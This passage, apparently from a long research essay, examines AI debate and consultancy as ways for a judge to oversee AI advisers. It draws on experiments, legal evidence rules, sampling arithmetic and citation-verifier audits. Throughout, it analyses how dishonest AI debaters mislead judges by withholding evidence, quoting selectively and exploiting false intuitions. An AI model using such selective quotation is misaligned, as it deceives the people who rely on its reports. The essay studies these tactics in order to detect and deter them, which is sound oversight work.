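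Suppose a judge asks the manufacturer's adviser whether the trial report contains anything that counts against the drug, and the adviser says no. If an honest adviser would always say this truthfully and a dishonest one would always say it falsely, the judge learns nothing from the answer, and a judge who was 50% confident that the adviser was honest should remain so. If a dishonest adviser accidentally revealed contrary evidence a quarter of the time, a denial would raise that confidence only to 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 57%. The judge would learn much more when the adviser did reveal something. In some of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, judges drew out the decisive passage through careful questioning, but the researchers expect this to become harder with longer sources and more skilful advisers.

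In debate, the honest debater has an incentive to show the evidence, so the judge doesn't have to extract it. Most of the errors in AI debates happened because the honest debater chose its quotations badly. Khan and colleagues often found that it never quoted a line in the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Honest debaters also repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of adding new ones. In the blood-pressure case, a debater making these mistakes would quote the description of the trial's methods twice and never quote the placebo figure.

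A more capable honest debater should make fewer of these mistakes, while a more capable dishonest consultant should hide evidence better. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 versions built from four models. They ranked the versions by how often they persuaded the judge, then had copies of each version debate each other on new questions. The AI judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Human judges also did worse in debate when the debaters were weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

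Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultancy result comes from the models' earlier training to be honest, which made them argue well for correct answers and poorly for false ones. Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts may have helped the dishonest consultants more because they had more room to improve. In debate, though, the honest side benefited more. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model might eventually find dishonest strategies that neither the people nor the models in these experiments thought of. Both teams' debaters date from 2023, so we can't assume the trend holds for the far more capable models of 2026.

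Judges would make some errors even if the debaters chose the best possible quotations. In 26% of the wrong verdicts on AI debates, the correct answer was hard to show by quoting the story. These cases were only about 3% of all debates, but the share would probably be higher for documents where the deciding fact is an omission or a pattern spread over many pages.

The rules of the debate also affect which errors occur. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge stopped after one round, before either side had replied to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the length at three rounds.

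The human debaters seem to have been better at exploiting judges' assumptions. False intuition played a part in 29% of the wrong verdicts on human debates but only 5% of those on AI debates. Part of this difference may exist because Michael and colleagues counted cases in which the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition, while Khan's team counted cases in which the judge relied on one. Still, an AI system that learned to do what the human debaters did would probably be harder to judge than GPT-4-Turbo was.

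### When the judge could read the source instead

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the simplest alternative, giving the judge the source. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from early 2024, played the debaters and consultants. It also served as a judge, as did GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. These texts were the QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles paired with yes-or-no questions, and experts' explanations of the correct answers to very hard science questions. The team sampled 128 questions for each task.

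On these three tasks combined, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or with no text. The exception was Gemma 7B, which did no better after a debate than with no text. Every judge did best when it read the article itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information better when it reads it directly than when debaters filter it.

A debate over excerpts is therefore a poor substitute for reading the source when the judge can do so. But the texts in these experiments were short enough for every judge model to read at once. A weak model might not do as well with a 900-page trial report, and the judge cannot access some sources.

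Gemma 7B's result also shows that a judge needs some ability to benefit from a debate. Khan and colleagues found that stronger models judged the same debates more accurately, regardless of how strong the debaters were. An honest debater may quote the placebo figure, but the judge still has to realize that the difference between 9 mmHg and 8 mmHg is what matters.

Kenton and colleagues confirmed that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but the effect was smaller than in Khan's study. Letting the debaters choose the best of four drafts made them more persuasive without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one also made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges can often settle questions about the QuALITY stories from the opening arguments. If so, these stories are a poor test of whether debaters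 can expose flaws in each other's arguments, which is supposed to be the main advantage of debate.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Debate beats consultancy in most of these experiments, but that may be mainly because consultancy is a weak baseline. Kenton and colleagues describe it that way because the consultant is wrong half the time.

The results of Michael and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the 50% rate matters. Human consultants who defended a false answer fooled 40% of judges, and overall accuracy was 74%. Assuming that half of the consultants were honest, judges were therefore right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant. If judges had treated a more reliable consultant the same way, their accuracy would have been 0.60 + 0.28s, where s is the share of the time that the consultant is right. This reaches the 84% achieved in debate when s is about 86%. With a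 consultant who was right more often than that, consultancy would have been more accurate than debate.

Kenton and colleagues found something similar in what they call *open consultancy*, where the consultant argues for the answer it believes. They selected existing consultancies in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have given itself. On the tasks with a hidden text, that answer was correct 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in *open debate*, where one debater defends the answer it believes and an opponent attacks it.

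The average doesn't separate out the cases that matter most to someone supervising an AI system, those in which the model believed a wrong answer. In these cases, judges in open consultancy usually accepted the wrong answer, while judges in open debate were much better at rejecting it. However, an opponent in debate sometimes talked judges out of a correct answer. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and the judge accepts everything it says, the judge will be right 95% of the time but will never catch a mistake. Debate makes more sense when missing a mistake would have serious consequences, or when nobody knows how often the assistant is wrong.

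A different baseline, *double consultancy*, gives the judge a consultant for each answer but doesn't let the two respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained its debaters to persuade the judge, includes this baseline. On easy questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time in debate, 82.2% in double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both sets. Hearing a case for each answer accounted for nearly all of that gap on easy questions and about five points of it on hard ones. The rest of the gap on hard questions may reflect the debaters' ability to respond to each other.

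This is a stronger reason to hear both sides than to let them reply to each other. A second debater can supply the missing placebo figure without replying to the first. Replies become useful when the first debater says something the second couldn't have predicted, such as that the trial was too small to show the drug's real effect.

### Does fiction flatter debate?

The QuALITY questions suit debate because the judge starts with no opinion, knows that exactly one of the two answers is marked correct, and can usually expect the story to contain evidence for it. In Michael and colleagues' debates, about a paragraph of quotation was usually enough to settle the question. These questions are closer to the example with one decisive passage than to the example with 20 weak ones, so debate should do well on them even if it fails on questions that depend on many weak passages.

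Michael and colleagues recognize this limit, noting that some knowledge comes from a very large number of examples and that an expert who has it may not be able to justify it with a few quotations. Khan and colleagues also leave open whether their results would hold when debaters must draw on a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

The dishonest AI debaters were probably also weaker than they could have been. Khan and colleagues report that their models often conceded when defending a false answer. The team reduced this problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answer for each question, but a model not trained to be honest might argue for the false side more forcefully.

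Flaws in the questions, by contrast, made debate look worse. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debate to bad questions, which assumed something false or had a marked answer that was plainly wrong. Their debaters also rated the marked answer as completely arguable in 10% of debates. Judges can't be expected to pick the marked answer reliably in such cases, however good the debate is.

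*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on disputed facts rather than fiction. Judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and consultants. The researchers gave it reference sources and had it cite them in its arguments. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, and analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges gave a verdict before and after it.

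Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was about 15 points higher in debate than in consultancy among judges with mainstream views, and about five points higher among sceptical judges, though the latter difference wasn't statistically significant. Judges were overconfident in both protocols, but less so after a debate.

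The consultants did the most damage when they argued against a judge's correct first verdict. In those cases, only 49% of judges still had the right answer at the end, and among judges with mainstream views only 39.5% did. These judges switched from a correct verdict to an incorrect one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

The consultants' 50% error rate affects this comparison too. Based on Rahman and colleagues' breakdown, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. By the same calculation as before, a consultant who was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate. This is much lower than the 86% in the fiction experiment because judges were wrong more often after these debates.

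The experiment by Rahman and colleagues doesn't directly test how well judges do when they see only quotations, because the judges already had beliefs about COVID-19 and were right on more than 60% of the claims before hearing any arguments. AI judges may have started with even more knowledge, since a model trained on text about the pandemic could have recognized some of the claims. GPT-4o judged these debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people, and reached up to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human participants. Part of that accuracy may have come from what the model already knew rather than from the debate.

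The smaller gain from debate suggests that the fiction results don't fully carry over, but the two kinds of experiment differ in too many ways to say how much of the difference is due to fiction. Like the questions about the stories, each COVID-19 claim has a single marked answer, and all of these experiments score judges on whether they pick it. They don't measure whether a judge would notice that a source leaves the question open, as the blood-pressure report does.

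## Asking for context, sampling the source and penalising omissions

In the experiments with hidden stories, judges saw only the lines that debaters chose to quote. If the source is in a public archive, or a custodian will release a few extra sentences, the judge can also demand evidence that neither debater wanted to show.

### Showing the sentences around an excerpt

The simplest demand is a *context window*, in which the software shows the judge a fixed number of sentences before and after any passage a debater quotes. With a window of two sentences, a debater who quotes the 9 mmHg fall also reveals the placebo group's 8 mmHg fall and the statement that the difference wasn't statistically significant. A window would also restore a qualifier cut from the end of a sentence, or the words "Early investigators believed that" in front of a borrowed opinion. The window works even with a lone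 adviser, because nobody has to suspect an omission first.

A window of text around a quotation won't reach a distant appendix. A debater who knows the window's size can also plan around it by quoting a favourable line with nothing damaging nearby, and a long source will usually have such lines. So a window should help more against careless quotation than against a debater who is trying to mislead.

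The judge also has more to read, since adding two sentences on either side of a one-sentence excerpt makes it five sentences long. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges saw about 970 characters of the story on average. With this added context, they would have seen about 4,850 characters, or 17.5% of the story, if every quotation had been a single sentence and none of the context had overlapped. That is still a modest amount of reading, but in hospital records each extra sentence may expose something private. A custodian could black out the private details, but one on the manufacturer's side could also black out the placebo figure.

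If the custodian has published a Merkle root for the source, a debater can't skip the placebo sentence and present the sentence after it as the next line, because the proofs would reveal the gap.

School debaters have to show more of the surrounding text, but only on request. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), which contains the rules for a large US network of competitions, requires debaters to produce the source of any evidence they read out. A copy of the page is enough if the pages before and after come with it. This saves reading when nobody doubts the evidence, but it relies on someone asking when there is a problem.

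The manual also bans ellipses inside quotations unless the original has them. Debaters may skip words when they read aloud, but the skipped words must stay in the written text, where opponents and judges can examine them. Private correspondence between a debater and an author isn't admissible, so debaters can't rely on a source that only they have had access to.

### Letting the opponent complete a quotation

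US federal courts let the opposing side decide what context is missing. Under Rule 106, as printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), when one party introduces all or part of a statement, the opposing party can insist that the court also hear the rest of it, or a different statement, if it would be unfair to consider the first one alone. This *rule of completeness* can bring in passages that a context window would miss, because it extends to other statements.

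Before an amendment took effect in December 2023, courts disagreed about whether a party that had quoted a statement selectively could keep the rest out as hearsay (roughly, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts). Under the amended rule, it can't. The drafting committee's note, which Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023) reprint in *Evidence*, gives the example of a murder defendant who admitted owning the weapon while also saying he had sold it months before the killing. If prosecutors introduced only the admission, he would seem to have said that he owned the weapon at the time of the murder. The committee reasoned that a party that presents such a distortion forfeits its right to object to the correction. The amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements, although whoever wants to add one must offer evidence that somebody made it.

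Under the rule, the addition comes in with the original excerpt, though courts may allow it later. The committee that first drafted the rule worried that a correction later in the trial would be inadequate, according to its note in Casemine's *Fed. R. Evid. 106*. This fits the experiments in which corrections worked less well on false beliefs that people had inferred for themselves. A debate protocol could likewise hold back each excerpt until the opponent has had a chance to attach a passage.

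An honest opponent can already quote the placebo figure in reply, so a completeness rule mainly helps by saving space. In the earlier example, a dishonest debater quotes a line about the clinic replacing its blood-pressure monitors. If the honest debater can attach the line about testing the new monitors without using its own allowance, it keeps that space for the main evidence. Counting the extra characters against the debater who raised the monitor change would also make selective quotation less attractive.

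If added context doesn't count against the allowance, an opponent could attach its whole case and call it context. Rule 106 avoids this by applying only if a party has created a false impression of a statement and the addition corrects that impression. According to the committee's note, a defendant who denied guilt and later admitted it can't insist on introducing the denial merely because it contradicts the admission. Under this test, an honest debater could attach the placebo figure to the 9 mmHg quotation, but would have to use its own allowance to quote a different trial that found no benefit.

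A court can usually read the whole document before it rules on what fairness requires, but the judge of an AI debate sees only the excerpt and the proposed addition. The judge can easily see that 8 mmHg on placebo changes the meaning of 9 mmHg on the drug, but can't tell whether a third passage would change it again. A completeness rule also depends on someone finding the missing passage, so it doesn't help a judge who has only a consultant.

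### Putting questions to the source

In earlier experiments, judges' accuracy barely changed when they questioned the debaters. Questioning a search tool or an impartial custodian could be more useful, since neither argues for a side. A request for every sentence containing "placebo" would return the 8 mmHg figure whatever page it was on. But the judge needs to know what to ask for, and this search would miss the figure in a report that only uses the term "the comparison group".

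A custodian also reveals a lot by answering questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a judge who may ask anything could work out a patient's details without reading any of the source. A custodian would therefore want to limit the number of questions, and the judge would have to choose them well.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study the extreme case of a single check. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not it is justified. Whether the listener should accept depends on two aspects of the case. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check at most one. The speaker can say anything and faces no penalty for lying. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that leads the listener to the fewest wrong decisions.

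In one of their examples, each aspect is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if the two values add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker does best by checking one aspect and accepting if it is at least ½, which gives the wrong answer 25% of the time. The listener can do better by letting the speaker choose which aspect to check, in effect asking for the speaker's best evidence, and accepting only if it is at least ⅔. This reduces errors to about 17%, and no other rule does better.

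This doesn't work when one aspect means nothing without the other. Suppose a suspect's lawyer says two witnesses contradict each other, and the court has time to investigate only one of them. Each witness could have given any of ten accounts, with every combination equally likely, so the court can't learn anything about whether the two agree from one account alone. Glazer and Rubinstein have the lawyer state what both witnesses said. The court then checks one at random and accepts the lawyer's claim if that description was correct. A lawyer whose witnesses disagree always passes. If the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misstate one account, and the court catches this half the time. The court is wrong in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

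The same method applies when a debater presents figures from pages 4 and 31 as results of one study. The debater should have to say which study each figure comes from before learning which page the judge will open. Otherwise it could lie only about the page the judge won't see.

Random checking can also partly replace an opponent. Suppose a request has three aspects, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not, and is justified if at least two do. The speaker names two aspects as favourable, and the listener checks one of them at random. A speaker with only one favourable aspect passes the check half the time, so the listener is wrong in 3 cases out of 16. Under a similar rule in Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier work on debates, the listener made no mistakes, because an opponent who knew the truth could always pick out the false claim.

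Some error is unavoidable if lying carries no penalty. For example, an employer may want to hire only people who did well in both of two previous jobs, but have time to call only one reference. The employer could reject applicants who claim two good records, but that would turn away those telling the truth. Otherwise, whichever reference the employer calls, someone who did well only in that job could make the same claim and pass. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule, the probabilities of error for three kinds of applicant (good in both jobs, good only in the first, good only in the second) add up to at least 1.

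With two aspects, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share δ of requests is justified, rejecting all of them gives an error rate of δ, and checking a random aspect gives an error rate of at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these can't exceed ⅓. The guarantee is much weaker for long documents. If a debater misdescribes one passage out of 20, a single random check finds it only 5% of the time.

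### Drawing passages at random

A judge who can open more of the source can choose excerpts at random. In the earlier example with 20 relevant passages, three favourable ones picked by an adviser justified only 51% confidence in A. Suppose the judge instead draws ten passages at random, and seven favour A. The three contrary passages cancel out three of the favourable ones, and the remaining four multiply the odds of A by (0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 29.6. The judge's confidence rises from 50% to about 97%.

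Most samples won't be as clear. A judge who sided with the majority of ten random passages, and tossed a coin for ties, would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for three passages and 97% for all 20.

This assumes the judge can draw from the relevant passages alone. If the 20 were scattered among 2,000, the judge would have to draw about 1,000 to see ten of them. Searching the report for "blood pressure" and sampling the results would be far quicker, although the search might miss some relevant passages.

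Random draws can also test a claim that nothing in the source contradicts an answer. If a share p of the passages contradicts the answer, the chance of drawing at least one such passage in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first two rows of the table use this formula, which is accurate when the source is much longer than the sample.

| Passages that contradict the claim | Chance that 20 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
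|---|---|---|
| 5% of the source | 64% | 59 |
| 1% of the source | 18% | 299 |
| One passage out of 2,000 | 1% | 1,900 |

Sampling is nearly useless when a single sentence decides the matter. A 900-page report may state only once that a difference was not statistically significant, and the judge would have to read almost the whole report to be confident of finding that statement. A judge who thought there was a 50% chance that the decisive sentence existed should still put it at 49.7% after drawing 20 other sentences. If the judge instead thought there was a 50% chance that 5% of the source contradicts the claim, drawing 20 sentences that don't contradict it would lower that chance to 26%.

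Unlike random sampling, debate is better at finding a decisive passage than at weighing many weak ones. A judge who can use both methods should therefore rely on debaters to find decisive evidence and on random sampling to estimate the balance of the remaining evidence.

The debaters and the custodian must not control which sentences are sampled. If the hospital has already published the root of a Merkle tree, the judge can pick position numbers at random and ask for the sentences at those positions, with proofs that they match the root. The hospital can't replace an awkward sentence with a harmless one, and the judge will notice if it refuses to produce a sentence. But it could have padded the report with harmless text before publishing the root, which would make the contrary passages less likely to be sampled.

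### Making omissions costly

An auditor doesn't have to find every misleading omission if the penalty is large enough to make omissions a bad bet. Let d be the chance that the auditor catches one. Compared with showing the passage, leaving it out gains the debater G if nobody notices and costs L if the auditor catches it. The expected gain is

(1 − d)G − dL,

which is negative when d is greater than G/(G + L). If the penalty equals the gain, the auditor has to catch more than half of all omissions. If it is nine times the gain, catching just over 10% is enough.

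These thresholds help in planning audits. When 5% of a long source contradicts the debater's claim, 20 random draws have a 64% chance of catching the omission, so a penalty of 0.56G would be enough. If the auditor examines only one debate in ten, the chance of detection drops to 6.4% and the penalty has to exceed about 14.6G. If only one sentence out of 2,000 contradicts the claim, the penalty has to exceed 99G, even with 20 draws in every debate.

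A penalty would also improve on Glazer and Rubinstein's results, which assume that the listener can't punish lies. In the example with two witnesses, the random check catches a lying lawyer half the time. If the penalty were larger than the gain from deceiving the court, the lawyer would do better not to lie, and the remaining 5% of errors would disappear.

The National Speech & Debate Association punishes some misleading quotation severely. Its manual defines *distortion* as adding or deleting words in a way that significantly alters the author's conclusion, such as removing a "not". A debater who does this loses the debate and has to leave the tournament. *Clipping* means claiming to have read out all of a marked passage after skipping part of it, and a debater who does it loses the round. The penalty is the same for presenting a view as the author's own when the author mentions it only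 to refute or characterize it, a rule that covers some misuse of reported opinions. None of these definitions clearly covers the 9 mmHg sentence, which is complete and accurate, so an opponent would have to point out the missing placebo figure in argument.

False accusations are penalised too. When a debater formally alleges distortion, clipping or invented evidence, the judge stops the round and examines the evidence. If the charge fails, the accuser loses. This should discourage weak accusations from debaters who expect to win. But a debater who cares only about the result should accuse whenever the charge is more likely to succeed than they are to win without it, so one with a 5% chance of winning should accuse if the charge has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. Debaters can also question evidence informally without this risk.

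Besides losing a round, school debaters in serious cases risk the Association telling their school or revoking their membership, and most students presumably care about that. Such a threat has no obvious effect on an AI debater unless its developer penalises it with a lower score during training or stops using the system. The judge in a school debate can also settle an accusation by looking at the page, whereas a custodian or an auditor with access would have to check a closed source.

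### Mistakes by honest debaters

Penalising every omission would constantly penalise honest debaters. Even if A is true, about six of the 20 relevant passages favour the other answer, and an honest debater who can show only three excerpts can't include them all. A workable rule would have to penalise debaters only for leaving out text that changes the meaning of a quoted passage or makes a claim about the source false, such as a claim that the report gives no placebo figure.

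Even this rule will catch some honest mistakes. The honest AI debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment often failed to quote a line that proved their own answer, and a debater that overlooks such a line could just as easily overlook a qualifier. Let q be the chance that a debater is penalized when it hides nothing on purpose. That debater expects to lose qL, so deliberate omission is a bad bet only if

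(d − q)L > (1 − d)G.

If the auditor catches 30% of deliberate omissions and never penalizes an honest debater, L has to exceed about 2.3G. If the auditor also penalizes 10% of honest debaters, L has to exceed 3.5G. If honest debaters are penalized as often as dishonest ones, no penalty is large enough to deter omissions, because hiding evidence doesn't increase a debater's risk of being penalized.

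Most of the penalized debaters may be honest. Suppose that ten out of 100 debaters hide evidence on purpose. At the same rates, the auditor penalizes three of those ten and nine of the 90 honest ones. If the penalty is heavy, honest debaters would probably protect themselves by quoting every qualifier they could find, which would use up space they need for their main evidence.

One remedy is to let debaters correct an omission before the full penalty applies. Under the Association's rules, a debater who loses a round for failing to produce a source may avoid disqualification by producing it within 20 minutes of the round, but the loss stands. Some penalty should remain after a correction, because otherwise a debater could leave out the placebo figure every time and supply it only when caught.

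An auditor can also check how often a debater's omissions help its own case over many debates. Deliberate omissions should nearly always help, whereas some careless ones should hurt. If careless omissions were equally likely to do either, ten in a row would all help about once in 1,000 times. But a debater looking for evidence for one answer may be worse at noticing evidence for the other, so a lopsided record justifies a closer look rather than an automatic penalty.

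### Special advocates

Some UK courts hear secret evidence that one party may not see. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a government law officer can appoint a *special advocate*, a security-cleared lawyer who represents that party's interests in the closed part of a civil case. The advocate reads the secret material, can argue that the excluded party should see more of it, and can challenge the government's account of what the material proves. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the excluded party without the court's permission.

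The arrangement shows that a hostile reader can examine a source while it stays confidential. A hospital could give an honest debater access to its trial report on similar terms. But the court in a closed hearing reads the secret evidence itself, while the judge of an AI debate relies on excerpts.

A surveillance report may also mislead a special advocate because of a fact that only the person under surveillance knows, and the advocate can't show that person the report and ask where they really were that evening. Debaters in the story experiments didn't have this problem because everything relevant to a question about a story is in the story. But an AI debater reading the trial report could quote an odd blood-pressure figure without knowing that a monitor had been faulty, and secrecy might prevent it from asking the clinic's staff.

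Courts have partly addressed this by requiring the government to disclose the substance of its case. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects, must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. A custodian could likewise release a short summary of the disputed passages to people who know the facts. Special advocates can do little about material they never receive, and the same is true of AI debaters, who cannot quote an appendix that the hospital withholds from both of them.

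## Letting another system read the source for the judge

An AI system, called a *verifier model*, could read the source for the judge of a debate and report whether a debater has used an excerpt fairly. A special advocate does a similar job by reading closed material for someone who may not see it. A verifier could also read a source that is open but too long for anyone to have time for, such as a 900-page report. The judge would no longer need an opponent to find the placebo figure, but would have to rely on the verifier.

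### From a statement to a verdict

Suppose a debater quotes the sentence about the 9 mmHg fall and adds, "Blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg on the drug, which is more than on placebo, and there were no serious side effects." A verifier could check this claim in four steps.

1. Split the statement into claims that can each be true or false. This one contains three.
2. Pair each claim with the excerpt offered for it. The claim about side effects has none.
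3. Search the source for passages that bear on each claim, including passages that count against it.
4. Return a short verdict on each claim, with the passage behind it.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones can change its meaning. If a debater writes that the drug beat placebo "in patients over 70" and the program drops those words, the verifier will check something the debater never said. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore tests whether each smaller claim keeps the qualifiers it needs, such as time, conditions and scope, and requires it to name people and things in full. But *Understanding before verifying* (2026) points out that a sentence with a citation may combine several propositions, so if it is left unsplit, a search may return evidence for only some of them.

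The same paper mentions a well-known case of misleading citation, a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Later authors widely cited it as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. The letter is real, so a program that only checked that it existed would have passed every one of those citations.

### Three questions about one excerpt

A judge might want to know whether an excerpt appears in the source, whether it supports a claim, and whether the source as a whole supports that claim. String matching or a hash commitment can answer the first question. The other two can have different answers, as the table shows for a debater who quotes only "Patients on the drug had a mean fall in blood pressure of 9 mmHg."

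| Claim | Does the excerpt support it? | Does the whole report support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug had a mean fall of 9 mmHg | Yes | Yes |
| Patients on placebo had a mean fall of 8 mmHg | No | Yes |
| The drug lowers blood pressure more than placebo | No | No |

A citation checker that receives only the claim and the excerpt gives the same verdict on the last two claims, although the report supports one and not the other. It can detect that the debater hasn't quoted enough, but not whether the missing text would support or undermine the claim.

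The first claim passes both checks but is still the misleading one. If the judge asks only whether it is true, even a verifier that has read the whole report will approve it. The verifier also needs to know which answer the debater is defending, so it can check whether the report supports the conclusion the judge is likely to draw.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far support from the excerpt can differ from support in the source. They asked 14 models to answer 222 questions about four US medical guidelines, one of them on high blood pressure, and to give a verbatim quotation with every claim. Another model then used the question, the claim and its quotations to judge whether the quotations supported every point. Claude Opus 5 gave at least one verified quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of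 the others had partial support. In one answer, the model said to tell a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but it quoted a recommendation for the aspirin that did not include a starting week.

The researchers then had a model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence. Including the claims for which it found enough evidence raised the share with full support to 85.1%. About four-fifths of the claims for which Claude Opus 5 had quoted too little had support in the text it had read. A judge who treated every failed excerpt check as a sign of deception would usually have been wrong about this model.

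However, that search looked only for text that supported a claim. In the trial report, it would find support for the 9 mmHg fall in the first sentence and stop before reaching the placebo figure. *SemanticCite* (2025), which checks citations against the full text, comes closer to what a judge needs, because it has a category for claims that get the main finding right but omit essential caveats.

### Missing support and misleading support in deployed systems

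A citation can fail because the source doesn't contain the claim, or because the source contains it but the answer still gives a false impression. Recent audits of AI products have measured the first failure much more thoroughly than the second.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the few audits that rate both sourcing and context. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%, such as a claim that the cited source didn't support or an answer with no source. In 14%, the answer lacked significant context, meaning that a non-expert wouldn't get a complete picture or might be misled. Much of the sourcing figure came from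 Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%. The EBU had told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, so the journalists were partly judging how well the assistants used their employers' work.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange advice sites to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages cited. The sentence distorted its source in 30.6% of cases, ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Most sentences either matched the page fully or had no basis in it. Few fell into the scale's intermediate levels, which covered faults such as a missing qualifier. Missing support therefore seems to be far more common than a subtle distortion of a single sentence. But this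 method compares one sentence with one page, so it would pass an accurate sentence about the 9 mmHg fall.

These percentages also depend on the verifier. Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and confirmed on samples that it mostly agreed with human raters. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a verifier that reads only the beginning of a cited passage can make the rate of unsupported claims look several times higher than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier audit of medical answers, SourceCheckup (2025), found that at least half of responses were not fully supported by their sources.

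*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which write long reports with citations, and counted one-sided answers separately from unsupported statements. On questions with more than one defensible side, GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers 54.7% of the time and Copilot's 94.8%. Nobody had assigned these systems a side to defend, so an ordinary assistant can give the judge a one-sided case, much as a debater does, even when each of its citations holds up.

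### When the verifier has read both sides

A verifier may find contrary evidence and then ignore it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. Xu gave AI judges the annotators' evidence directly, so they couldn't miss one side because of a failed search. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. On 150 claims whose evidence the annotators had labelled as conflicting, four recent models answered "supports" or "refutes" 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. A panel of three older models did so 18.7% of the time.

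One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu built a second test, VitaminC-Mixed, by joining a passage that supports a claim to one that refutes it. The four models gave one-sided verdicts on 24.0% to 38.0% of the claims with conflicting passages. These figures are harder to interpret because many of the passages come from Wikipedia before and after an edit, so siding with the later version may sometimes be right.

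The instructions made a large difference to the models' verdicts. In the main tests, Xu described conflicting evidence in detail, told the models not to reduce it to "refutes", and gave three examples. When Xu only named the four options and briefly explained each, one-sided verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. But the shorter instructions also cut false reports of conflict by between 2 and 15 percentage points, according to Xu's table of results, although one passage of the paper describes an increase.

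Xu separately asked each model whether the evidence pointed both ways and required a quotation for each side. Two models gave answers reliable enough to use, and they identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had given a one-sided verdict. A verifier should therefore report the evidence on each side as well as its verdict. Having the models list that evidence before giving a verdict reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four, but most of the errors remained, and one model began to report conflict much more often where there was none.

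The blood-pressure report is closer to a case of insufficient evidence than to one of conflicting evidence, because the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Xu had only 35 AVeriTeC claims of this kind, and the four models gave one-sided verdicts on 8.6% to 28.6% of them. A verifier that made this mistake would tell the judge that the drug beats placebo, or that it doesn't, when the trial doesn't establish either.

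Xu proposes a controller that decides whether to release a verdict. A separate model splits the claim into parts and looks for any part with mixed evidence. If it finds one, the controller changes a one-sided verdict to "conflicting". The controller then withholds any remaining one-sided verdict if the panel's confidence is too low. The separate model caught 13 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence (46%), but it also wrongly flagged 21% of claims whose evidence pointed one way. When each method released one-sided verdicts on about 28% of claims, 20.0% of the controller's were wrong, compared with 20.7% for the confidence threshold alone. This difference could easily be due to chance.

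The rates in Xu's tests also depend on labels that people find hard to apply. Two reviewers independently relabelled 20 of the claims. One labelled three as conflicting and the other labelled two, but they didn't choose any of the same claims.

### Why omissions are hard to find

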